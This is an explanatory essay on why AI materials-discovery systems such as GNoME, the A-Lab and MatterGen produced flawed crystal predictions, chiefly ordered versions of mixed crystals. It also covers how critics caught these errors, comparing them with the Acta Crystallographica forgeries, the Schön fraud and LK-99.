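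Leeman and colleagues call fitting only the target a positive testing strategy, a search only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. Such a search favors sorted structures because their lower symmetry gives the program more quantities to adjust, which can improve the fit whether or not the atoms are really sorted.

An overall fit score can hide the most important evidence. A missing peak can rule out a model, yet it may worsen the score no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering the magnesium and nickel should raise the peak at 18.4 degrees from 33% to 59% of the strongest peak's height. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated this peak, which suggests that the metals were mixed, but the A-Lab still counted the synthesis as a success.

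Better fitting would not help with metals that scatter X-rays almost equally. For two alloys containing iron and cobalt, Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that ordering these two metals onto separate sites would add peaks with at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest one. They had fitted both ordered and mixed models, so they knew that the data could not distinguish between them in these cases. Their search software also added a fully mixed version of every ordered structure to the list of candidates.

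### The winner's curse

A search that keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted energies from a huge pool will keep many whose predicted energies are too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose a search covers 10,000 candidates. One hundred are stable, with energies 20 meV per atom below the hull, and the other 9,900 lie 30 meV above it. The energy estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 15 meV, so the mean absolute error is about 12 meV. A candidate passes if its estimated energy is below the hull. About 91 of the stable compounds pass. An unstable compound passes only if its estimate is at least 30 meV too low, which happens about 2.3% of the time, but that still lets through about 225 of them. Fewer than a third of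 the 316 compounds that pass are stable. The estimates for the unstable compounds that pass are on average 36 meV too low, even though the errors across all 10,000 candidates cancel out.

Cutting the standard deviation to 10 meV would leave about 98 true winners and 13 false ones. Accuracy helps a great deal when stable and unstable compounds are this far apart, but many real candidates are much closer together. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports 554,054 GNoME structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull. The list of structures on the hull has 384,870 entries, so roughly 170,000 more seem to lie above it by 1 meV per atom or less.

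Early models produced many false positives. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) reported false-positive rates of 25–38%, and warned that the rates would be much worse in a real search for new materials. *Matbench Discovery* added that even an accurate model can produce unexpectedly many false positives if its predictions lie close to the hull.

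Newer models predict stability much better. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys* (2026) tests networks that predict energies in place of DFT. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of "stable" predictions that are right with the share of stable compounds found, and has a maximum of 1. The stronger group scored 0.82 to 0.92, while most models trained on Materials Project data scored 0.45 to 0.74. The test counts anything within 25 meV per atom of the hull as stable, because two DFT databases differ by 6 to 8 meV. The best networks therefore come close to reproducing DFT, but even a perfect copy of DFT would omit mixing.

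GNoME's DFT run on each promising candidate removed most of the networks' lucky errors, but not DFT's own. Merchant and colleagues rechecked some compounds with r²SCAN, a more accurate form of DFT. Of the compounds with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project. This is reassuring about the energies of ordered cells, but the r²SCAN runs also used ordered cells at absolute zero, so they could not show the effect of the missing entropy.

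Other databases differ more widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues found 31 of their targets in more than one database, and 14 of these were below the hull in one and above it in another. They had selected Ti₂Pt₈Si and Ti₂Pt₈Ge because the Open Quantum Materials Database placed them on the hull, but neither predicted structure formed. The two compounds are now 4 to 5 meV per atom below the hull in that database, but 90 and 103 meV above it in Alexandria.

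Some errors that happen to make compounds look too stable also recur. A search for stable compounds would tend to pick out the ones whose stability the Materials Project's ytterbium fault overstates. GNoME probably inherited this fault, since ytterbium was not among the five elements whose settings its researchers updated.

Neglected entropy and energy errors are both most likely to make a prediction wrong when the predicted margin of stability is small. Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Gautier and colleagues, who obtained the predicted ordered structure for 15 of 16 compounds. Six of those products formed without impurities, and all six lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. That is about five times the median margin of the eight Florida targets that formed either the predicted structure or another ordered one. Gautier and colleagues also stayed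 within one well-understood chemical family, so the wide margins may not fully explain their success. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between predicted stability and success in the A-Lab, but they counted mixed products as successes, so their result is a poor test of whether materials form with the predicted order.

### From one cause to thousands of errors

Merchant and colleagues illustrate their partial swaps with double perovskites, in which one metal replaces half of another's atoms and the two often do occupy separate sites. The same operation on rare earths gives compounds such as TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, whose parent has 12 rare-earth atoms in its cell. Cheetham and Seshadri count 15 of these chemically similar elements, including yttrium. Dividing the 12 sites among any three of them gives 25,025 possible formulas from a single parent.

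Few of the formulas made by swapping rare earths in a parent compound would be in a database. Most would have energies close to the convex hull, because replacing one rare earth with another barely changes the bonding. A search that calculates stability at absolute zero would accept any that fell slightly below the hull, so a single parent could produce many nearly identical mistakes.

GNoME's design also multiplied these mistakes. After each round, Merchant and colleagues added the new stable crystals to the set used as starting points for the next round's swaps, so one wrongly sorted crystal could lead to others. They also made unusual swaps more likely and dropped an early rule that charges must balance after a partial swap, because it excluded too many candidates. Dropping that rule may help explain some of the improbable charges that critics noticed.

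These errors also consistently lower symmetry, because sorting atoms into a regular sequence can remove symmetries from a crystal but cannot add any. The parent of AcEr₃B₂₄ is a cubic boride like LaB₆, with a cell edge of about 4.1 Å. Arranging one actinium atom for every three erbium atoms in a regular sequence makes the pattern repeat only every 16.5 Å in one direction, so the crystal is no longer cubic. Errors without a common cause would not be expected to favour low symmetry, and many would not affect symmetry at all. Thousands of errors that all lower symmetry produce the excess of low-symmetry space groups that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's list.

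Peng and Zhong point out that ignoring disorder can produce false negatives as well as false positives. Some mixtures are stable only because of their entropy, and a search at absolute zero discards them. Readers of the list can't notice these mistakes because the discarded mixtures never appear on it.

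## Have later generators repeated the same mistakes?

MatterGen, a generator from Microsoft, is the clearest test because its developers knew about the mixing problem before they published. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) cites the critics of the A-Lab, and the team wrote a program to recognise sorted versions of mixed crystals. They then had a laboratory make one of MatterGen's predictions, TaCr₂O₆. The product was a mixed crystal, and a chemist has since argued that it belongs to a series known since 1971.

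GNoME mostly swapped elements in known crystals, but MatterGen generates structures directly. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. In training, a program scrambles known crystals in small steps, shifting the atoms, distorting the unit cell and blanking out the elements until only noise remains. The network learns to undo each step, so it can turn noise into a crystal. Zeni and colleagues trained it on about 600,000 computed crystals from the Materials Project and the larger Alexandria database. Further training on crystals with calculated properties lets users request a particular stiffness or magnetism. Microsoft presented MatterGen as "going beyond the limited set of known" materials.

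MatterGen's network assigns one element to each atom, so every structure it produces is ordered. It can propose ordered versions of a mixed crystal but not the disordered crystal itself.

### A check for mixed crystals

In the first version of the paper, the researchers counted a crystal as new if it was missing from their reference set. In the published referee reports, one referee cited Leeman and colleagues and called this definition "certainly not enough". The researchers agreed and wrote a new program, the ordered-disordered structure matcher. They also added 117,652 disordered ICSD crystals to a reference set of 850,384 ordered ones.

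Suppose a generator proposes two versions of NaKCl₂, one with the metals in alternate layers and the other with them in alternate columns. The matcher compares them in four steps:

1. It runs a standard geometry test, which checks whether the same elements occupy the same places. In this case they do not.
2. It checks whether any two elements are similar enough to share a site. Their electronegativities χ (how strongly each atom attracts electrons) must satisfy |χ₁ − χ₂| ≤ 1, and their atomic radii r must satisfy 2|r₁ − r₂|/(r₁ + r₂) < 0.3. Sodium and potassium pass, with an electronegativity difference of 0.11 and a radius difference of about 20%. Neither metal passes with chlorine.
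3. It rewrites one of the crystals as a mixture, with half a sodium atom and half a potassium atom on every metal site.
4. It repeats the geometry test on the mixture and the other crystal, letting an ordinary site match a mixed site that includes its element. The two crystals now match, so the program counts them as one material.

To compare a prediction with a known mixed crystal, the program needs only the last step.

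The researchers based the limits in step 2 on the ICSD, where 95% of the pairs of elements that share sites fall within them. They tested the matcher on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 known alloys, and it linked every version to the right parent and none to a wrong one. They warned that the test may understate the risk of wrong matches, because few of the alloys shared a formula. The test also didn't cover the harder case where a generator proposes proportions of elements that nobody has reported, since each ordered version came from its own parent and should have had matching proportions.

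With the matcher, 61% of a million structures from MatterGen counted as new, compared with 68% under the standard test. In a search for strong magnets, it reduced the number of new and stable candidates from 248 to 59.

But the matcher can match two ordered crystals only if their formulas agree exactly, and it can match a prediction to a known mixture only if both contain the same elements in proportions that agree to within 10%. Zeni and colleagues called it an open question whether different proportions of the same elements make different materials, and chose to treat them as different.

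### How the researchers chose and made TaCr₂O₆

The researchers generated 32,768 structures, asking for particular values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a solid resists being squeezed from all sides. They kept the 7,919 that contained oxygen, because oxides are often easier to make. A network that estimates energies put 2,196 of these within 50 meV per atom of the convex hull. Removing duplicates and known materials with the matcher left 551. Of these, 432 failed a vibration test, which rejects crystals whose atoms would slide into another arrangement if slightly disturbed. DFT put 75 of the remaining 119 within 30 meV of the hull, and experts picked four to make.

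Only the synthesis of TaCr₂O₆ succeeded. The laboratory milled chromium with tantalum oxide and heated the mixture in air, ending with 36 hours at 1,500 °C. The predicted crystal has the structure of rutile, a common titanium oxide mineral, but with tantalum and chromium in a regular sequence that triples the length of the cell. In the product, the two metals shared the same sites at random. Zeni and colleagues reported this but still considered the compound new. They concluded that about 98% of the sample was disordered TaCr₂O₆ and the rest chromium oxide.

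### Juelsholt's reanalysis

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, refitted the MatterGen team's public X-ray data, starting from a model of Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂. Massard and colleagues reported this mixed rutile crystal in 1971, and Astrov and colleagues solved its structure in 1972. The crystal's cell edges are within 1% of those of the MatterGen product. The oxygen positions in the two published descriptions match to within measurement error after a quarter turn of one crystal, although they look different as published.

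| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Metals in the mixed crystal | 33% tantalum, 67% chromium | 43% tantalum, 57% chromium (±2) |
| Leftover chromium oxide, by weight | about 2% | about 10% |
| χ² of the fit (1 is ideal) | 3.596 | 1.508 |
| Atomic displacement values | zero | physically possible |

An atomic displacement value describes how far an atom strays from its site as it vibrates. A value of zero is impossible because it would mean that the atom never moves. Vibration weakens the peaks in an X-ray pattern, so a model without it has to match the weaker peaks in some other way, such as with less tantalum on the metal sites. Tantalum has 73 electrons to chromium's 24 and scatters X-rays much more strongly. Juelsholt blames the zeros for the difference in composition. Another possible reason is that Zeni and colleagues built their mixed model by giving the metal sites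 the same proportions as the predicted formula.

The new composition is also uncertain. Juelsholt could get realistic displacement values only by adding a correction for the X-ray instrument, whose details the MatterGen team had not reported. Fixing the displacement at a tenth of the refined value still gave 41% tantalum, though with a much worse fit. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

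The starting powder had two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. The mixed crystal and leftover oxide together contain about 1.8 chromium atoms per tantalum atom in Juelsholt's fit and about 2.1 in the MatterGen team's. Given the uncertainties, either fit could be right.

Tantalum normally has a charge of 5+ and chromium 3+, which balance in the known compound but not in TaCr₂O₆. Before publication, a referee objected that tantalum in TaCr₂O₆ would need an unstable charge of 6+. The MatterGen team answered with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures the charges of atoms near a surface. They found tantalum at 5+ and chromium at both 3+ and 4+, which balances if half the chromium is 4+. The referee accepted this explanation but noted that 4+ chromium is uncommon. Juelsholt's composition also needs about a quarter of the chromium to be 4+, so finding both chromium charges does not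 determine which composition is right.

### How a known crystal got through

The known mixed crystal was in the reference set that the researchers used to check for novelty, but not in the training data. The training data did contain three ordered rutile crystals with the formula TaCrO₄, which has the same proportions as Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂. The title of Juelsholt's paper refers to MatterGen predicting "compounds from the training dataset", which is true of these ordered crystals. Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆.

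The matcher could not link the prediction to the three ordered crystals, because their formulas differ. It probably missed the mixed crystal because of the 10% rule. Tantalum makes up a third of the metal in the prediction and half in the known crystal, so the program may never have compared them. It is unclear exactly how the program applies this rule, though, because Zeni and colleagues list Fe₁₅Ni as a match for a known alloy with a fifth less nickel. Juelsholt suspects instead that the program could not recognize the same crystal described with different axes. That seems less likely, because the standard geometry test can compare such descriptions.

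The X-ray analysis was also incomplete. Unlike the A-Lab's software, the MatterGen researchers tested whether other compounds fitted the pattern. They tried eight structures on or near the convex hull, including two mixed ones, but not the mixed rutile form of TaCrO₄. A convex hull contains only ordered crystals, so searching it is a poor way to find a known mixed structure.

One of the eight may have been a database error. The Materials Project lists a rutile Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, but Juelsholt points out that the rutile structure distorts when tantalum exceeds 65% of the metal, and Ta₂CrO₆ has 67%.

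### Whether the composition counts as new

Chemists can make a rutile crystal with any share of tantalum up to about 65%, so the series contains endless unreported compositions. Juelsholt argues that a new composition matters only if the elements were not known to mix in that structure or in that part of the range, or if the exact composition has an especially useful property. The first condition is not met here, because the series was known.

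In the second case, the researchers had asked MatterGen for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, of 200 gigapascals (GPa). DFT gave 220 GPa for its proposal, TaCr₂O₆. Pressing a diamond tip into the pellet at four places gave values from 141 to 169 GPa. Zeni and colleagues took the highest as the best estimate, because gaps between the grains lower the reading. Other researchers had measured 181 GPa for the known compound, so Juelsholt considers the known compound harder than TaCr₂O₆. That evidence is weak because the 12 GPa gap is smaller than the spread among the four readings, and bulk modulus is not the same as hardness. But there is also no sign that TaCr₂O₆ is better than its known relative.

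Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and they do not appear to have replied in print. The team could still say that the predicted formula is new under their own definition. Their claim to have made it is harder to defend, because on Juelsholt's figures the sample is slightly closer to the known compound than to the prediction. Di Gianluca and colleagues accept that chemists made the mixed crystal in 1971.

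### The other MatterGen predictions

The only other published MatterGen predictions that Juelsholt could identify as known compounds were some iron oxides that the MatterGen team had already said were probably sorted versions of mixed crystals. One of these is Mn₅Fe₃O₈, whose predicted cell is about twice as long as it is wide. If the length were exactly double the width, its X-ray pattern would be identical to that of an ordinary mixed oxide with the rock-salt structure. The matcher linked this prediction to a known mixed oxide, so the matcher did catch some mistakes of this kind.

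A chemist can still recognise familiar faults in the formulas of other predictions. The referee who questioned TaCr₂O₆ also questioned the three candidates that the laboratory failed to make. Chemists had made Cr₂MoO₆ at high pressure in 1978, but the matcher classified it as new because the ICSD does not list it. LaMoO₄ would need lanthanum with an unstable charge. Mn₃NiO₆ would need nickel with a charge of 3+, while 2+ is stable at high temperatures. The attempt to make it produced a known manganese-nickel oxide instead.

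Zeni and colleagues also list 17 crystals, from a batch of 1,024, that their calculations classified as new and on the convex hull. One is TbCe(Ho₂Te₃)₂, in which three rare earths occupy separate sites, the same feature that made Cheetham and Seshadri distrust GNoME's TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄. If the three are counted as one element, the crystal has one metal atom for each tellurium atom, as in rock salt. The matcher compares only crystals with the same elements, so it could not link this prediction to a simpler telluride with one rare earth. Another of the 17 is KCl₈, in which the one potassium atom can supply an electron to only one of the eight chlorines. GNoME's TbSmF₃₀ has a similar shortage of electrons. Nobody has shown that these two newer predictions are wrong, but a human reader can find the old warning signs in them.

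### Testing 34 predictions from databases

MatterGen's four candidates are too few to show how often such predictions fail. Di Gianluca and colleagues arc-melted a larger sample of 34 compounds. These came from public databases rather than a generator, but two of the three databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria, supplied MatterGen's training data.

| What formed | Number of targets | Example |
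|---|---|---|
| The ordered structure that at least one database ranks as most stable | 6 | ZrPt₅Si |
| A different ordered structure with the right formula | 2 | YCoSi₃ |
| A disordered parent (three cases uncertain) | 10 | Hf₂MoIr |
| Another mixed crystal | 1 | ScPd₂Au |
| Several other compounds | 11 | GdFeGe₃ |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 | ScPdCu₄ |

Three of the products, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new ordered compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues were also the first to report a structure for YCoSi₃. Counting GdPt₂Ge as a success requires some leniency, because it formed the structure that Alexandria ranks lowest in energy, not the one in the database the researchers chose it from.

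Mixing was a common cause of failure but did not account for most failures. The elements separated into several compounds as often as they formed the two kinds of mixed crystal combined. Where the researchers could identify these compounds, most were already known. GdFeGe₃, for example, became three known compounds. Heat can cause this, and so can a database that lacks competing compounds or contains wrong energies. Such database errors probably caused the A-Lab's failure with La₅Mn₅O₁₆, so this kind of failure is not new either.

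The researchers found two warning signs that need no new DFT calculations. The first was a high probability that the formula would be disordered, as estimated by a published model trained on known crystals. None of the 14 targets with a probability above one half formed the predicted compound. The second was failing the vibration test that the MatterGen team had also used. For eight targets, every structure below the hull failed this test, and none of the eight formed. Eleven targets had a disorder probability under 0.2, passed the vibration test and lay below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database. Eight of these formed an ordered compound with the right formula, and none of the other 23 did.

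That separation is impressive, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds. It may also favour familiar chemistry. The 34 targets came from three lists. The first used combinations of three elements with no reported three-element compound, and none of its ten targets formed. The second used combinations with exactly one such compound, and three of 16 formed. For the third, the researchers used the disorder model to exclude likely mixtures, and five of eight formed. But a later literature search found four of those five in earlier papers. The fifth, YAl₃Cu₂, has a structure already known for the same elements in other proportions.

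Di Gianluca and colleagues note the same problem in a 2025 project by Prein and colleagues, who made seven of 16 database targets. Chemists had reportedly made six of those seven before. Choosing safer predictions may therefore increase the success rate without producing many new materials.

### What generators fail to propose

All these failures involve compounds that somebody could examine. A generator can also fail by missing a real, stable compound. Inspecting the output cannot reveal this error, just as it cannot reveal the mixtures that a search at absolute zero discards. Researchers can detect it only if they already know a compound that the generator should have found.

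*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a previously unknown structure type in GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄. The group, which includes Schoop, grew crystals of both compounds by exploratory synthesis. The structure alternates two familiar kinds of slab, one of tin with gadolinium or lutetium and the other of tin with nickel. A search of the ICSD and the Materials Project by geometry found no equivalent.

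The group then tested whether two diffusion models could produce this structure. Its repeating cell has 48 atoms, more than the 20-atom limit of MatterGen's usual training set, so they used versions trained on larger cells. GdNiSn₄ was not in the training data, and LuNiSn₄ appeared once, with an incorrect structure. They generated 10,000 candidates for each formula with MatterGen, and none matched.

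The researchers gave the second model, DiffCSP++, much more information: the formula, the space group and the kind of site each atom occupies. In 10,000 attempts for each compound, it still produced no match at the standard tolerance. At a loose tolerance, it produced six matches for GdNiSn₄ and 13 for LuNiSn₄.

Zero matches in 10,000 attempts means the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models could never find the structure. The test was also strict, because the group compared the raw candidates without first using a calculation to move the atoms to their lowest-energy positions. It covered only one structure type, which the group chose because it was new and unusual, so it does not show how often generators miss stable compounds in general.

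The generators seem to have failed to propose the correct structure. By DFT, that structure has an energy 36 to 77 meV per atom below the one in the databases. GdNiSn₄ lies on the convex hull and LuNiSn₄ only 2.9 meV above it. If either generator had proposed the structure, the usual stability check would probably have accepted it.

The wrong structure for LuNiSn₄ dates from a paper published in 2000, which described one layer of tin as a square grid with many half-filled sites, some of them impossibly close together. Zhang and colleagues showed that the tin atoms in this layer actually form pairs in a regular pattern. The 2000 paper had made the reverse of the usual mistake by describing an ordered crystal as partly disordered. The Materials Project now lists six compounds of this family with the wrong symmetry and does not list GdNiSn₄. When researchers recalculated these entries with DFT,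 the atoms apparently moved part of the way towards the true structure, but the symmetry imposed at the start prevented them from reaching it.

Zeni and colleagues' results give a broader measure of omission. They held back two sets of experimentally known, ordered crystals and checked how many appeared among 10 million MatterGen structures. MatterGen reproduced 1,206 of the 1,739 crystals held back at random (69%), but only 1,013 of another 4,387 that had been missing from the Materials Project in July 2022 (23%). The second figure is probably a better guide to how MatterGen handles unfamiliar chemistry. More attempts would have found more of both. MatterGen reproduced over 2,200 real crystals that it had never seen, which is strong evidence that it can propose compounds that chemists can make.

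Older methods also miss compounds. GNoME's main route swapped elements but kept the parent crystal's structure, so it could not have found a new stacking of slabs. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared such swaps with four generative methods. Swaps produced more new materials that were stable, though many closely resembled known ones, while the generative methods were better at proposing new frameworks. Newer generators may therefore miss fewer unusual structures than GNoME did, even though they missed this one.

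The failures since GNoME therefore include both old and new kinds, but most of the wrong predictions are of the old kinds. Researchers now check for mixing, and the remaining mistakes tend to involve mixtures with unreported proportions or combinations of elements. Omission is also an old problem, but the critics of GNoME and the A-Lab could not have measured it by examining the predictions.

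## Was a repeated pattern necessary to catch the mistakes?

Experts can catch some flawed predictions even when the flaws don't repeat. TbSmF₃₀, one of GNoME's 384,870 predictions, contains about five times as much fluorine as its two metals can hold, and it would be just as implausible if every other entry in the list were correct. Repetition did affect how critics judged the other predictions. They read only a few hundred and came to distrust a whole class of them, largely because the same mistake kept turning up.

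Critics of AI materials systems have caught mistakes in three ways. A single item may break a known rule, such as the rule that charges must balance. Several items may share an oddity that would prove little in any one of them. Or the output as a whole may have an unlikely distribution, even if every item looks possible.

| Route | Case | What gave the fault away | Items a critic had to see |
|---|---|---|---|
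| One item breaks a rule | TbSmF₃₀ (GNoME) | Far too much fluorine | 1 |
| One item breaks a rule | Mg₃NiO₄ (A-Lab) | An expected X-ray peak is missing | 1 |
| One item breaks a rule | TaCr₂O₆ (MatterGen) | The fitted atoms never vibrate | 1 |
| Several items share an oddity | TbSmSeO₂, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ and others (GNoME) | Nearly identical metals sit on separate sites | Several |
| Unlikely distribution | Space groups (GNoME) | Far too many crystals have low symmetry | 384,870 |
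| Unlikely distribution | Success rate (A-Lab) | Nearly all the successes had earlier reports | 57 |

How much a single item can prove depends on whether the rule it breaks has exceptions. Atoms in a crystal always vibrate, so one displacement value of zero is enough to show that something is wrong with a fit. The rule that similar metals share sites does have exceptions, and someone who applied it only to the A-Lab's KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ would probably have been wrong about that compound.

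Repetition matters most for rules that have exceptions. Suppose that one in ten predictions with similar metals on separate sites is correct. A critic who rejects one such prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, so its defenders can reasonably argue that it is an exception. If a list contains 20 such predictions, the defenders would have to argue that all 20 are exceptions, which is extremely unlikely if the cases are independent. The critic still can't tell which of the 20 are correct, though about two probably are. The cases are also not fully independent, because if chemists have misjudged how readily two metals mix, the error affects every compound that contains both.

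### Four referees and one new compound

Published criticism records the mistakes people caught, but seldom the ones they looked at and missed. MatterGen is an exception, because *Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. Three referees read the first version of the paper, which described no laboratory work. One objected to the lack of experimental validation, so the researchers had TaCr₂O₆ made. A fourth referee, a specialist in synthesis and characterisation according to the replies, joined for the second version.

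One of the original three referees, a specialist in magnets, looked at the output as a whole. The referee worried that MatterGen produced very many low-symmetry compounds, although most known compounds fall into a few space groups, but did not consider this a fatal flaw. They suspected that energy relative to the convex hull was not all that mattered. They also asked how the team distinguished compounds that differed only in site occupancy, and noticed that every structure file in the supplement was labelled P1, the least symmetrical space group. The researchers corrected the labels, agreed that judging stability at absolute zero can favour low-symmetry crystals, and added a discussion of this limitation.

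The referee whose citation of Leeman and colleagues led to the matcher for mixed crystals specialized in AI materials discovery. The referee also pointed out that the number of stable structures fell by a factor of 25 if they had to lie on the most complete convex hull, rather than within 100 meV per atom of it. The researchers replied that a strict limit would have excluded TaCr₂O₆, which lies 24 meV above the hull.

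The synthesis specialist found a reason to doubt each of the four laboratory targets, either because its charges were improbable or because it had been synthesized before. The specialist could raise these objections without seeing a repeated pattern, using only knowledge of chemistry and its literature.

None of the four referees raised the two faults that Juelsholt later found. The structure that the MatterGen researchers reported included the displacement values of zero, and the researchers told the referees that tantalum and chromium were disordered in the product. Two referees had already asked about disorder or site occupancy, and one had cited a paper by Leeman and colleagues, whose main finding was that disordered products often turn out to be known compounds. In the published reports, no referee asked the obvious next question, whether chemists already knew this mixture. The referee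 who had cited Leeman and colleagues wrote that the main concerns were now "addressed very well".

Knowing the pattern was therefore not enough to catch an example of it. One possible reason is that the new matcher seemed to have dealt with disorder in general, so nobody thought to check this compound for it. The referees also had a long technical supplement to read and may not have had the files from the X-ray refinement. Juelsholt, however, considers a thorough inspection of the refined values an essential part of reviewing any paper that reports a crystal structure, and in this case that would have meant looking at a few numbers. Juelsholt's criticism appeared in April 2026, about 15 months after the MatterGen paper.

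### Crystals made from recycled data

Crystallographers had dealt with suspicious swaps of elements before. *Acta Crystallographica Section E* publishes several thousand crystal structures a year. In an *Editorial* (2010), its editors announced that at least 70 structures, mostly published in 2007, were fakes. The forgers had taken genuine X-ray data, usually from a compound correctly described by other chemists, and replaced one or more of its atoms. A copper compound could become a "new" compound of zinc, nickel or iron. To hide the reuse, the forgers usually changed the dimensions of the unit cell by less than 4% and deleted some of the measurements. In one case, they made 18 structures from one data set.

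The discovery began with odd features in individual structures. Ton Spek was testing the journal's checking software on back issues when it raised alerts that nobody could explain. Some were rigid-bond alerts. Two firmly bonded atoms should vibrate by almost the same amount along the line between them, and a mismatch can mean the model has the wrong element in one position. Some structures also had unusual distances between metal atoms and their neighbours. When the editors' team followed these up, they found that several structures were based on identical data.

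The team then searched for other papers by the same corresponding authors. Toine Schreurs of Utrecht University had written a program that compares two data files, and it showed that every problem structure shared its data with at least one other. Two authors at Jinggangshan University and their co-authors agreed to retract 41 and 29 papers, respectively.

Repetition was necessary to show fraud, because an honest chemist could mix up two data files once, but not 18 times with a different element each time. Co-editors had rejected other suspicious submissions, but reasonably took each for an isolated case of incompetence or honest error. Still, the individual structures contained enough evidence to raise doubts much earlier, and one careful reader could have rejected some of them without seeing the pattern. Some were chemically impossible but still passed review.

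The editors also thought they could not easily have found the fraud without the authors' data files. Critics cannot use a pattern in the data if they can see only the conclusions.

### Noise that matched

The case of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, is better evidence for the strong claim. From 2000, Schön and colleagues reported that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups tried for two years to reproduce the results and failed. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), these failures made physicists frustrated and uneasy but were not evidence of tampering, since the technique might have been hard to master.

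Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that managers at Bell Labs heard of some problems in autumn 2001 and put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The following spring, researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn of Princeton University that two of Schön's papers, on slightly different materials, contained very similar curves. Even the random noise matched. Schön said that the figures had been mixed up and published a correction. Then Paul McEuen of Cornell University found the same noise in a third paper, on a different material. Sohn and McEuen later found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the number of suspect papers to six.

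Each of these curves looked normal on its own. The fault was that they matched, so an expert who read only one of the papers could not have seen it. A third copy also made it much harder to believe that somebody had used the wrong file by mistake.

Bell Labs set up a committee, which examined 24 allegations. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, sorted them into three classes that roughly correspond to the three routes:

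- **Substituted data.** In a paper on the plastic polythiophene, two curves for different conditions were identical except for one point, once the committee divided one of them by 3.96.
- **Results that contradict known physics.** In a paper on carbon-60, the electrical resistance fell much more sharply than it should in such a thin layer. The upper part of the curve came from a formula and not from measurements.
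- **Unrealistic precision.** A preprint on insulating films reported results that fitted a bell curve so closely that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements. Physicists had also expected a curve of a different shape.

The last two faults were each visible in a single paper. Physicists who wanted to copy the technique had studied the preprint on films intensely, but apparently none of them suspected fraud from its statistics. McEuen, who had found the substituted curves, had not known about the invented data and was shocked by it. Investigators went back to these papers because of the matching noise, though the papers already contained other evidence. They also needed luck, because Schön had deleted almost all the raw data and the committee had to work from files embedded in old drafts.

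Schön said the substituted data sets could have been honest mistakes, but Beasley and colleagues wrote that "the recurrent nature of such mistakes suggests a deeper problem." They still judged each of the 24 allegations separately. They found misconduct in 16, called another six troubling but unproven, and set aside two that had no clear connection to a publication. Repeated mistakes can show that evidence is worthless without showing whether the claim is true, and they did not rule on whether the claimed effects were real because no original data or working devices remained.

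### One claim and dozens of tests

LK-99 was a single claim, so there was no pattern across claims. In late July 2023, a start-up in Seoul announced that this compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or pressure. The evidence was a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet and a sudden tenfold drop in electrical resistivity at 104.8 °C.

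Less than a month later, *How Science Sleuths Showed LK-99 Isn't a Superconductor* (Garisto, 2023) described how other researchers had explained both observations. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who specialises in copper sulfide, recognised the temperature because copper sulfide changes its structure at 104 °C, and its resistivity then drops steeply. The recipe for LK-99 leaves 17 parts of copper and five parts of sulfur for each part of the intended compound, and the Seoul team had reported copper sulfide in its sample.

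A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this explanation by varying the impurity. Resistivity rose smoothly on cooling in a sample with 5% copper sulfide, but dropped sharply near 112 °C in a sample with 70%. A team at Peking University traced the partial levitation to ordinary magnetism. A Max Planck group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals without any sulfur, which were purple, transparent and insulating, with a resistance of millions of ohms.

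So experts can thoroughly refute an isolated claim. For LK-99, explaining the original signal was much more convincing than failing to reproduce it. The early failed replications were inconclusive, as they had been for Schön's work. The A-Lab's critics used the same kind of argument as Jain when they fitted its X-ray patterns with known compounds.

But refuting LK-99 took dozens of replication efforts, and it helped that the claim was famous enough to reach a chemist who knew the right number by heart. An obscure entry in a long list gets no such attention. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try every compound in GNoME's list once.

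### What repetition added

One argument that repetition was necessary is that people often explain away isolated oddities. Journal editors took them for incompetence, Bell Labs managers took them for sloppiness, and a MatterGen referee accepted an uncommon charge on chromium as the explanation for an odd formula. Most of the doubtful GNoME entries break only the loose rule about mixing, so a defender can call any one of them an exception. The record of caught mistakes is also biased, because it leaves out the isolated ones that everyone missed. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, told Physics Today in 2002 that fabricated data very seldom came to light there, but "we don't know what's not being caught."

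This argument shows that people often miss or excuse isolated mistakes, not that they can't catch them. The A-Lab's critics needed only one plot to reject each of the worst fits, and Juelsholt needed only one compound to catch a mistake. When mistakes got through, the evidence was often already available, but nobody had looked at it closely or taken it seriously.

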